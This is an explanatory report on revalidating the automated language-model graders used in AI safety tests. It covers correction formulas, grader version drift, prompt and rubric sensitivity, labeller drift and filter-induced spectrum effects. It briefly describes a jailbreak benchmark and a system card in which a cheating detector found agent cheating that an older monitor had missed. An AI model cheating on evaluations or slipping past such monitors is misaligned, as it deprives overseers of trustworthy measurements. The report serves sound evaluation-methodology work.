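# When to revalidate the automated graders used in AI safety testing

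## What a grader validation shows and how it stops holding

An automated grader is a program, usually a prompted or fine-tuned language model, that labels or scores the outputs of another AI system. Safety testers rely on graders because one test of a chatbot or an AI agent can produce thousands of responses, more than people have time to read. Before trusting a grader, the testers have people label a sample of the responses and compare those labels with the grader's to measure how often it errs. They then assume those error rates hold for everything the grader labels afterwards. Meanwhile, the developer retrains the tested model or changes its filters, and the company hosting the grader may update the grader. At some point the old error rates no longer match the grader's performance, and somebody has to revalidate the grader, which means measuring its error rates against human labels again.

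People use automated graders instead of labelling everything by hand to save time and money. RAND, an American research institute, found that its best grader did as well as a small pilot group of non-expert humans while taking several orders of magnitude less time and money. However, the graders in its study had mean errors of 9 to 25 percentage points.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. In it, a graded violation rate supports a premise such as "fewer than 1.5% of responses to harmful requests break the rule", so errors in the grader carry over to the premise.

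### How people measure a grader

The procedure at MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, is typical. Testers send 1,200 prompts to the tested system, meaning the AI model and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), filters and tools. They store each response and pass it, with the prompt, to the grader, which labels it violating or non-violating. A violation is any output that breaks the rule under test. Software then combines the labels into a score.

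To validate the grader, people label a sample of the same outputs under the same rule. Testers treat these human labels, called reference labels, as correct when they score the grader. Comparing the two labels on each sampled output gives four counts. True positives are violations that the grader flags, and false negatives are violations that it misses. False positives are acceptable outputs that it flags, and true negatives are acceptable outputs that it does not flag. As in medical testing, "positive" means that the thing being looked for is present.

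Sensitivity is the share of true violations that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it leaves unflagged. Some benchmarks publish the complements of these rates. For example, *AILuminate* (2025), which introduced MLCommons's main safety benchmark, defines a "false-safe rate" as the share of violating responses that the grader passes, which equals one minus sensitivity.

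In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, a language model judged whether paired items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers then used those two figures to correct the model's judgments on 65,704 pairs, about 400 times the number of labelled pairs. They list as a limitation that this correction assumes constant error rates across the whole set.

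### Old error rates and a false improvement

Suppose a tester collects 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are violations, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. It flags 180 of the 200 violations and 98 of the 9,800 acceptable outputs, 278 in all. The flagged rate of 2.78% overstates the true rate of 2% because acceptable outputs are so common that even a 1% false-alarm rate yields 98 false alarms, more than the 20 violations the grader misses.

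A tester who knows both error rates can undo this. The flagged rate has two components:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction formula:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language-model graders and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for screening tests. It works only if the grader does better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. In the example, the correction gives 0.0178 / 0.89, which is exactly 2%.

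Now the developer fine-tunes the tested model. The true violation rate stays at 2%, but the violations take a different form, which lowers the grader's sensitivity to 0.60.

| | Before the fine-tune | After the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| True violations in 10,000 outputs | 200 | 200 |
| Violations flagged (true positives) | 180 | 120 |
| Violations missed (false negatives) | 20 | 80 |
| Acceptable outputs flagged (false positives) | 98 | 98 |
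| Acceptable outputs left alone (true negatives) | 9,702 | 9,702 |
| All flagged outputs | 278 | 218 |
| Violation rate, corrected with the old error rates | 2.00% | 1.33% |

With the old error rates, the formula now gives 0.0118 / 0.89, or 1.33%. The system seems to have improved by a third, and the premise of "fewer than 1.5%" seems to hold when it doesn't. The raw flagged count fell by only 22%, but the correction makes the apparent improvement larger because it subtracts the constant false alarms and attributes the whole remaining drop to better behaviour. With the new sensitivity in the denominator, the formula gives 0.0118 / 0.59, or 2% again.

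The flagged count doesn't expose the problem, because an unchanged grader would also produce 218 flags if the system had improved to about 133 violations. Overall agreement with human labels is little help too. It falls only from 98.8% to 98.2% while the number of missed violations quadruples, and even a grader that flagged nothing would agree with people on 98% of these outputs.

Chance-corrected measures are more informative than raw agreement. Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could have. In the example, kappa falls from 0.75 to 0.57. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 graders with human labels and found a large gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers, 85% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa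 of about 0.48. But kappa still combines misses and false alarms into one number, and a safety case needs them reported separately.

The formula also fails when the flagged rate is below one minus specificity, because the corrected rate comes out negative. Researchers usually set it to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. The grader flagged nothing in that batch, so the correction returned zero or less.

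### What belongs to the validated configuration

The correction assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new outputs as on the labelled sample. The share of violations can change, and Lee and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased when it does. They defend the assumption of constant error rates by pointing out that testers commonly use the same grader and prompting on both sets of outputs, but the error rates can also change if the outputs differ.

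Sensitivity is an average over the violations the tested system produces. Suppose the grader catches 95% of blatant violations and 45% of veiled ones. If 180 of the 200 violations are blatant and 20 are veiled, it catches 171 and 9, for a total of 180 and a sensitivity of 0.90. If the fine-tuned system produces 60 blatant and 140 veiled violations, the same grader catches 57 and 63, for a total of 120 and a sensitivity of 0.60.

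Fiedler (2026) measured an effect of this kind in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The same grader marked two models' answers to the same biology exam questions. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula, was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates made it appear 33 points less accurate.

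These were weak graders on a capability test, and a small denominator magnifies any mismatch, so a grader as good as the one in the example is unlikely to produce a reversal that large. Evidence from safety tests still points in the same direction. In tests of AI agents reported by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, graders disagreed with human annotators in about 23% of cases for one tested model and about 28% for another. For most languages the graders were more lenient than the annotators, which in a safety test means they missed violations.

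So the error rates describe the validated configuration: the exact grader, tested system, test set and labelling rule used to measure them. Changing any of these can change the error rates.

| Part | Example of a change that can move the error rates |
|---|---|
| Grader weights | The tester switches to a newer model |
| Grader prompt | New wording makes the grader stricter |
| Rubric (the written grading criteria) | The criteria gain an exception for fiction |
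| Decoding settings | A higher temperature makes verdicts more random |
| Answer parser | The code that extracts the verdict misreads a new answer format |
| Tested model | Fine-tuning changes how violations are worded |
| System prompt of the tested model | Responses become longer or more hedged |
| Filters | A filter removes the blatant violations and leaves the hard ones |
| Test prompts | A new attack or language brings unfamiliar outputs |
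| Labelling rule | People move the line between acceptable and violating |

A grader's validation results can depend heavily on the test set. In the comparison by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 looked nearly equal as graders on MT-Bench, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.49, but scored 0.28 and 0.88 on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness. A grader validated in one language may also need checking in others. In the ten-language exercise behind Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages*, each participating institute had people check the grader in its own language.

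Decoding settings are easy to overlook. Earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues found that graders repeated their own verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. A tester can fix the temperature but can't control the weights behind a hosted model, and the provider may make a silent change to them, meaning one it doesn't announce. For this reason, Norman and colleagues, who ran all their evaluations within five weeks in March and April 2026, call their results a snapshot.

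Testers can tell that a grader's configuration has changed since validation only if someone recorded the original. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), public AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to validate graders against human judgements on a representative sample and to record the model version, provider, code version and scoring settings of each run. The institutes do not say how often to repeat the validation.

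### A published validation

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more detailed validations of a safety grader. The benchmark measures how often AI systems give harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The grader first checks for a refusal, then decodes any disguised text, and then gives the response two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it helps someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation.

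The reference labels cover 859 responses, which the team generated from 15 prompts, 10 attacks and 12 tested systems. Nine human reviewers independently labelled the first 40. Their inter-rater reliability was 0.88 on the final verdict, but only 0.54 on the acceptability score and 0.63 on the help score. A single reviewer then labelled the other 819, so any habit of that reviewer is now part of the standard for measuring the grader.

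The sample is also narrower than the benchmark. The full test uses 264 prompts across eleven categories of harm, while the sample's 15 prompts average fewer than two per category. Two attacks were added to the benchmark after the team froze the labelled set, so the set has no examples of them. The team also used the 859 labels to choose among candidate graders, and error rates computed on the same labels would make the chosen grader look more accurate than it is.

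Maple and colleagues used the same grader configuration for all tested systems and keep a record of its component models, prompts, decoding procedures and thresholds. In describing the calibration, they give no expiry date and name no event that would call for new labels. Unsafe responses rose by an average of 7.57 percentage points under attack, against 19.8 in version 0.5 of the benchmark, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the difference as better safety because the tested systems, prompts, attacks and graders all differ. MLCommons reports that version 0.5's grader had a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. If those are shares of the violating and acceptable responses, respectively, such a grader would flag about 2,900 acceptable outputs in the 10,000-output example, along with 166 real violations.

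In version 1.0, three of the eight tested systems had lower unsafe-response rates under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues list real robustness and the grader's behaviour among the possible causes, and the two are hard to separate. A grader that misses more violations in the unusual formats that jailbreaks produce would create the same pattern.

### Revalidation, recalibration and monitoring

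Testers can respond to a suspected change in three ways. Revalidation means measuring the error rates again without changing the grader. Recalibration means adjusting the grader's scores, or the threshold above which a score counts as a violation. Monitoring means tracking figures that need no new human labels, such as the flagged rate. Statistical papers can use these terms differently. For example, Lee and colleagues use "calibration dataset" for the human-labelled sample from which they estimate sensitivity and specificity, so collecting a new one is revalidation in the sense used here.

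After the fine-tune in the example, monitoring would show the flagged count falling from 278 to 218, but not why it fell. The tester might then have the grader rescore an anchor set, a fixed collection of old outputs with reference labels. An anchor set can expose a silent change in the grader, but here the grader hasn't changed. It would still score 0.90 on the old outputs, and the tester would be wrongly reassured. Only a new sample of outputs from the current tested system, labelled by people, would show that the grader now scores 0.60 on them.

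The tester could then recalibrate the grader. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed violations but cause more false alarms, and because both error rates would change, the tester would have to validate the grader again. Some graders can't be recalibrated this way. The one that Maple and colleagues describe returns a verdict without a confidence score, so it has no final threshold to adjust. Its operators would have to change a prompt, a component model or a rule, which would create a new configuration.

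How urgent this is depends on the tolerance, the largest change in grader error that leaves the safety conclusion standing. With 218 flags and a specificity of 0.99, the premise of "fewer than 1.5%" holds as long as sensitivity is above roughly 0.80. The validated sensitivity was 0.90, so it could fall by about 0.10 before the premise failed, but the fine-tune lowered it by 0.30. A tester can calculate this margin beforehand and use it to choose triggers, the events that require a check or a revalidation under a rule fixed in advance.

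If a grader fails the check, results issued since it last passed may also be wrong. A look-back is a review of all those results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports a small correction of this sort, which lowered a web-browsing score from 74.72% to 74.01% after a better cheating detector found nine cases the old one had missed.

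## When the grader changes

In the 10,000-output example, the developer changed the tested system and the grader stayed the same. A change in the grader can produce an equally false result. Suppose the tested system still produces 200 violations in 10,000 outputs, a true rate of 2%, but the company hosting the grader replaces it with a stricter version. The new version flags 95% of violations instead of 90%, and 3% of acceptable outputs instead of 1%. It raises 484 flags instead of 278, and the correction formula, still using the old error rates, gives a violation rate of 4.3%. A more lenient version that flags 75% of violations and 0.5% of acceptable outputs would raise 199 flags, for a corrected rate of 1.1%.

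Both versions differ from the original mainly in strictness. A stricter grader catches more violations but raises more false alarms, so sensitivity goes up and specificity goes down. A more lenient grader does the reverse. A change can also make the grader better or worse at telling violations from acceptable outputs, and then both rates can rise or fall together.

### Model names and what they refer to

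Testers request a hosted grader by name, and providers make different promises about what a name refers to. Anthropic says that a name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 always refers to the same weights and configuration, and that any update gets a new name. Before the 4.6 generation, its undated names were aliases for the newest dated version, so the model could change while the tester's code stayed the same. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved its chat-latest alias to a new model in June, August and October 2026 and will keep updating it regularly. The changelog shows that the alias has moved, but not whether the new model grades more strictly.

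A grader's behaviour can change even when the model's name doesn't. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models process images, without changing their names. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who uses either model to grade screenshots should revalidate the grader after such a notice.

Testers can find unannounced changes only by looking at the model's behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used log probabilities, which show how likely the model considers each possible next word or word fragment. They could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning by requesting one log probability at a time. The method works only if the provider returns log probabilities, which OpenAI doesn't do for GPT-6 Astra.

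Providers also retire fixed versions. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down the dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anyone whose validated grader runs on GPT-4.1 will need a different model by 14 January 2027, and the recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, is much newer. Testers at least have notice, so they can run both models on the same outputs while the old one still works.

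### How far a new version moves the scores

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how version changes affect the marking of student essays, using methods that education researchers developed for human markers. The study covers 2,377 essays and 12 graders built on models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. There are 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, with human scores from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 essays are in English, each scored by two trained people. Graders scored every essay three times. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

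The 12 graders included five pairs of an older and a newer model. On the Portuguese essays, switching from the older to the newer model shifted the average score by more than chance could explain in all five pairs. In the table, a positive shift means the newer model is more lenient. Agreement is measured with a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Change of grader | Shift in average score (points out of 1,000) | Change in agreement with human scores (90% interval) |
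|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Two successive updates moved Claude Sonnet in opposite directions, so the effect of one update doesn't reliably predict the effect of the next. An update can also make a grader useless. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a grader gave 93% of proposals the same score after moving from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2.

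Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change graders' strictness but not their agreement with people, which would have made the changes hard to notice. But none of the five pairs met the preregistered standard for unchanged agreement, and agreement clearly changed in four of them. Testers who measure agreement again after an update will therefore often notice a change, but they may miss it if they rely on correlation, which a uniform shift in scores doesn't affect. From Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.53, while the average score fell by 133 points. Across all 12 graders, correlations stayed between 0.47 and 0.56, although average scores differed by up to 219 points.

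The changes are larger in scientific peer review. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027 before it announced its decisions. The models rated papers from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept. In a preregistered test on 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 voted to accept 62% and Claude Opus 5.5 only 10%. Ninety-five papers moved from accept to reject and none moved the other way. On 60 papers, the share of accept votes fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. For comparison, about 24% of all initial human reviews gave a 3 or 4.

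Opus 4.6 and 5.5 are several releases apart, and some of those releases changed the results more than others. On a smaller sample that all 20 models reviewed, five successive Opus versions voted to accept 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12% of the papers. Across the three companies, six of eleven steps between consecutive generations lowered the acceptance rate by 25 percentage points or more, while the other five changed it by 12 points or less. So a tester can't tell from the version number whether an update made much difference.

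Guo also tried to remove the gap with instructions. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 voted to accept 92% of the smaller sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. To find the source of the gap, Guo removed the scores from the written critiques and had each version rate the other's. The newer critiques alone lowered the accept share by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. After the critiques were rewritten in neutral language, Opus 5.5's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6's listed 12. A third model judged that the papers supported most of the weaknesses from both versions. Much of the added strictness therefore arose before the model chose a rating. Safety graders that reason in writing before reaching a verdict could change in the same way, and moving the final threshold would not undo the change in their reasoning.

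### Fixed probe items, anchor sets and recalibration

Sunkavalli kept 12 essays out of the main analysis as fixed probe items and had every grader score them at temperature 0 at three points during data collection. Probe items need no human labels, because the tester only compares a grader's new answers with its old ones. The probes detected one event. The provider restricted Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model between the Portuguese and English rounds, which made all 12 probe requests fail and left the study without English scores from that grader. Any request would have exposed the restriction, so this is weak evidence about whether 12 items can detect a silent change. But it shows that a grader can become unavailable in the middle of a test, leaving the tester unable to finish with the validated configuration.

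In a later analysis that was not preregistered, Sunkavalli tested how many essays it takes to detect a new version. The old and new versions score the same essays, and a paired test checks whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, this caught four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of comparisons. The smallest change, 19 points between two Opus versions, needed about 100 essays because the differences varied widely from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of 47 points or more. The average over 20 essays is therefore uncertain by at least 10 points, which can easily hide a shift of 19. With 100 essays, the uncertainty can fall below 5 points. The tester needs stored scores from the old version, since that version may no longer be available.

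Comparing grader versions reveals a change but not which version is closer to the human standard. An anchor set can show both because its items have reference labels. In simulations in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), re-scoring such a set identified a silent grader update in all 60 runs.

But old items can understate a change. Guo found a gap of 68 percentage points between Opus 4.6 and 5.5 on one sample of new submissions and 44 on another, but only 14 points on 21 papers from the previous year's conference. A newer grader may also have seen published anchor items in training. Given only the titles of papers with published decisions, Opus 5.5 named the correct first author in all 27 cases where it offered a name. Guo left recognised papers out of the comparison, but a tester with a public anchor set may not know which items the grader recognises. It is safer to keep the set private and add recent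 outputs to it.

Once testers know that a grader has become too strict, they can adjust its scores by their average difference from human scores. Sunkavalli tried this with Nova Lite, using 100 human-scored essays to estimate the difference and a pass mark of 600. Before the adjustment, 56% of all essays failed despite a passing human score. Afterwards 10% did, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the grader still misclassified 26% of essays. Adjusting by an average can't correct disagreements about individual essays. If failing an essay corresponds to flagging an output, the adjustment removed many false alarms but led to more missed violations, which a safety tester might not want.

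Another way to adjust peer-review scores is to have each version accept its own top 30% of papers. With this rule, Guo's two Opus versions agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 with raw ratings, but their agreement with human reviewers did not measurably improve. Safety testers can't use this rule because it fixes in advance how many outputs the grader flags, and the share of violations is what they are trying to measure.

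### Does a stronger grader need a new check?

A tester might argue that a better grader doesn't need checking. If the new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one, the old error rates at worst overstate the new model's errors, so a safety conclusion that held with them should still hold.

Switching to a better grader can make the corrected violation rate less accurate if the correction still uses the old grader's error rates. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are violations, a true rate of 2%, and the new grader has a sensitivity of 0.98 instead of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.998 instead of 0.99. It flags 196 of the violations and about 20 acceptable outputs, 216 in all. Correcting that count with the old error rates gives a violation rate of 1.3%, below the 1.5% limit, because the formula subtracts about 100 false alarms when there were only about 20. Leaving out the correction would give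 2.2%, which is close to the truth, but a tester comparing it with the old grader's uncorrected 2.8% from last month would wrongly conclude that the system had improved.

A newer or larger model is not always a better grader either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases by the company MiniMax on four sets of human-labelled answers. Of 18 tests between neighbouring models in each series, only two showed a reliable gain after correction for the number of tests. Both came from the step between the two smallest Qwen3 models, which raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers. None of the nine MiniMax tests showed a reliable gain. On a broader set of 894 pairs, the largest Qwen3 model was no more accurate than the smallest,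 at 76.9% against 77.9%.

These tests could have missed small gains. Even if accuracy hasn't changed, the old error rates may no longer hold, because two graders with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. One might miss violations while the other raises false alarms.

Yang and colleagues found that stronger graders were less biased. When they swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts, and the MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%. This is a good reason to choose a stronger grader, but the tester still has to measure that grader's error rates before using them in a correction.

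Testers also replace graders with cheaper ones. They know when they make this change, but not which errors the new grader introduces. Some check the replacement by asking whether a grader from another company reaches the same conclusion. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han, 2026) tested this approach on 4,000 chatbot comparisons that people had already voted on. Five graders produced rankings that correlated with the human ranking at between 0.17 and 0.89. Requiring two low-cost graders from different companies to agree raised the share of conclusions matching the human one by 10 percentage points. But the gain came from filtering out one poor grader, which a small human-labelled sample could also have exposed.

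### Edited prompts, rubrics and parsers

Testers control the grader's prompt and can see every edit to it, but they may underestimate an edit's effect. Zhang (2026) measured this effect on safety verdicts in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* Zhang collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them with 12 different prompts. All 12 used the same definition of harm, but some asked the grader to check each claim in a response and others asked for one overall judgement. Some also gave the grader an expert role.

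For DeepSeek V3, the share of responses graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the grader's prompt. Most of the variation came from surface wording. When prompts kept the same structure and kind of role, rewording alone moved the rate by up to 20 percentage points. One of the stricter wordings called the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist", while a milder one called it a "senior AI safety evaluator", although the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing.

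The effect also depended on the tested model. GPT-4.1's harmful rate varied by only 2 points across all 12 prompts. Asking for one overall judgement raised DeepSeek's rate but lowered MiniMax M2's from about 3% to under 0.5%. So a tester can't measure the effect of a new prompt on one system and subtract it from the results of all the others. Zhang had no human labels, so it's unclear whether the stricter prompts caught more real violations or produced more false alarms.

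Changing a rubric can have equally unpredictable effects. When Sunkavalli replaced a five-part rubric with a single overall score, some graders became stricter and others more lenient on the same essays. The shifts ranged from 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores in one direction to 0.41 in the other.

How the answer parser handles unreadable answers can change the error rates even when the grader's judgement stays the same. In Zhang's experiment, Zhang left out the 4.6% of answers that were unreadable. Other testers might count them as acceptable or as violations. If 4.6% of answers in the 10,000-output example became unreadable at random and the parser counted them as acceptable, sensitivity would fall from 0.90 to about 0.86. Counting them as violations would add nearly 450 false alarms to the original 98.

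When evaluation software can't read a grader's answer, users find out only if the software records the failure. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues had pairs of graders debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for some pairs. But the software had recorded every unreadable first answer as a vote for answer A, and had kept neither the original text nor a note of the failure. Yang and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. Moving a grader to different evaluation software carries a similar risk, and some testers have to move. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation service, including its graders, and directed users to another program, Promptfoo.

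### Temperature and repeated calls

Sunkavalli compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and found that the setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the grader. It hardly affected strictness, and the average score moved by no more than 9 points out of 1,000 for any of the 11 graders. In a safety test, a higher temperature would therefore mostly affect borderline outputs, making some correct verdicts wrong and correcting some errors. Testers can usually see and set the temperature, but GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom value, so anyone who switches to it from a grader validated at temperature 0 also gives up that setting.

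Averaging several calls is a common remedy for random variation. It can't repair bias. If a grader's scores are off by a constant amount *b* and vary randomly with variance *σ²*, the expected squared error of the average of *k* independent calls is

expected squared error = *b²* + *σ²*/*k*

Averaging more calls reduces only the random variation between them, not the grader's bias. In Sunkavalli's study, the strictest grader scored essays 189 points too low on average, and its scores typically varied by about 43 points between calls. A single call therefore has a typical error of 194 points, and averaging more calls cannot reduce that below 189.

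Majority voting on yes-or-no verdicts can increase misses, because it makes the more likely verdict even more likely, including when that verdict is wrong. If a grader flags a veiled violation 30% of the time, a majority of five independent calls flags it only 16% of the time.

In practice, repeated calls to the same grader don't make independent errors. Yang and colleagues found correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 among the errors in a grader's repeated votes, using Qwen3 models on LLMBar. Five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Combining different models also helped less than it would have with independent errors. Testers who change the number of calls still have to revalidate, because a five-vote grader has different error rates from a one-vote grader.

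### From essay scores to safety verdicts

Most of this evidence comes from essays and scientific papers, where a stricter grader can lower nearly every score. A safety verdict is either acceptable or violating, so added strictness changes it only for outputs near the line between the two. Zhang's results fit this. Across the 12 prompts, the harmful rate varied by 40 percentage points for copyright requests, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harm. It varied by about 4 points for chemical and biological weapons and cybercrime, and not at all for harassment. A 133-point shift on an essay scale therefore can't be converted into a drop in sensitivity.

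Small shifts can still matter more in safety tests than in essay marking because violations are rare. In the example with the stricter grader, a loss of two percentage points in specificity accounted for most of the rise from 2% to 4.3%.

The human scores are also less reliable in peer review than in a typical safety test. Across the ICLR submissions in Guo's data, one reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of the other two, so some of an AI reviewer's apparent error is noise in the human ratings. This doesn't weaken the comparisons between versions, because the versions reviewed the same papers.

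Sunkavalli's 20-essay check may not work on safety verdicts either, because a shift large enough to change an essay score may be too small to flip a verdict. If a new version lowered sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80, it would miss four of 20 labelled violations instead of two, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The essay and peer-review studies do show that an update can make a grader substantially stricter or more lenient. That is enough reason to revalidate after a version change, but estimating the new error rates takes labelled safety outputs.

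### When the human standard moves

A grader's error rates can also change because people change their minds about what counts as a violation, even if the grader and the tested system stay the same. Suppose the labellers in the 10,000-output example decide that 50 outputs they had accepted are violations, and the grader had flagged 10 of them. The grader now flags 190 of 250 violations, so its sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The total number of flags is still 278, so tracking it would not reveal the drop. An anchor set with the old labels would not reveal it either, because the grader's verdicts still match those labels as well as before.

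Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, described this problem early on and called it criteria drift. They watched nine industry practitioners build graders for a program that extracts names from social media posts. The participants needed criteria to label the outputs, but they worked out many of their criteria by labelling. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants, for example, first rejected any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept answers in which most items were proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier labels.

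A design study with nine participants can't show how common such changes are, but the mechanism matters for revalidation. If people form their criteria partly in response to the outputs, a tested system that produces new kinds of output can also change the standard people apply. Shankar and colleagues warn that any change to the system could have this effect.

Later studies measured how much people's judgements change. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, usually a few weeks apart. The reliability of the overall rating was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could be chance. Between the two rounds, the team tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings. Its new ideas seemed better in the second round, but the improvement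 disappeared when the team adjusted for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. Judging research ideas depends more on taste than applying most safety rules does, so safety labels should change less, except in borderline cases.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a sudden change in a single labeller judging examples of a rhetorical device in research papers. The labeller marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a second batch labelled on a different day, with no trend within either batch. Of 80 hidden repeats, 67 received the same label both times. Only two changed to "annoying" and none changed away from it, so the change was hard to detect even with 80 repeats, although it nearly doubled the rate.

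Testers should revalidate the grader when the human standard it is judged against changes. An edited labelling rule or a new team of labellers is easy to notice, but testers can detect a gradual change in one person's judgement only by having people relabel some old outputs, mixed in with new ones so that the labellers don't know which are which. If the new labels differ systematically from the old, testers should relabel the anchor set before using it to judge the grader.

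## When the tested system changes

A grader's error rates can also change when the tested system starts producing different outputs, even if the grader and the human standard stay the same. This can happen when developers add an output filter, a program that checks each response before the user sees it and replaces any it classifies as harmful with a refusal.

In the 10,000-output example, the grader catches 180 of 200 violations. Suppose 150 of the violations are blatant and 50 are subtle, and the grader catches 98% of the blatant ones and 66% of the subtle ones. The developer then adds a filter that removes 140 blatant violations and no subtle ones.

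| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant violations | 150 | 10 |
| Subtle violations | 50 | 50 |
| Blatant violations flagged | 147 | about 10 |
| Subtle violations flagged | 33 | 33 |
| Violations missed | 20 | about 17 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The filter has cut the true violation rate from 2% to 0.6%, but most of the remaining violations are of a kind that the grader often misses. The number of missed violations barely changes, because the filter mostly removed violations that the grader would have caught. If the tester corrects the new flagged rate with the old error rates, the estimate is 0.47%, and a premise of "fewer than 0.5%" wrongly appears to hold.

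### The spectrum effect

The sensitivity and specificity of a medical test depend on the mix of people who take it, which medical researchers call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, which warned that a clinical study with too narrow a range of people with or without the disease can misrepresent how a test performs in practice. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, the differences they observed depended partly on the severity and location of the disease.

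The effect arises because most diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and every test has some measurement error. A small error can push someone near the cut-off to the wrong side, but it rarely changes the result for someone far from it. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test. It would appear more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either definitely pregnant or very likely not, than in the wider community, where some are in the first days of pregnancy.

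They also describe a doctor who reads two reports on the same hypothetical test for bacterial infection. The first compared hospital patients who had the infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. The second covered the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first report's figures and a 50% chance by the second's.

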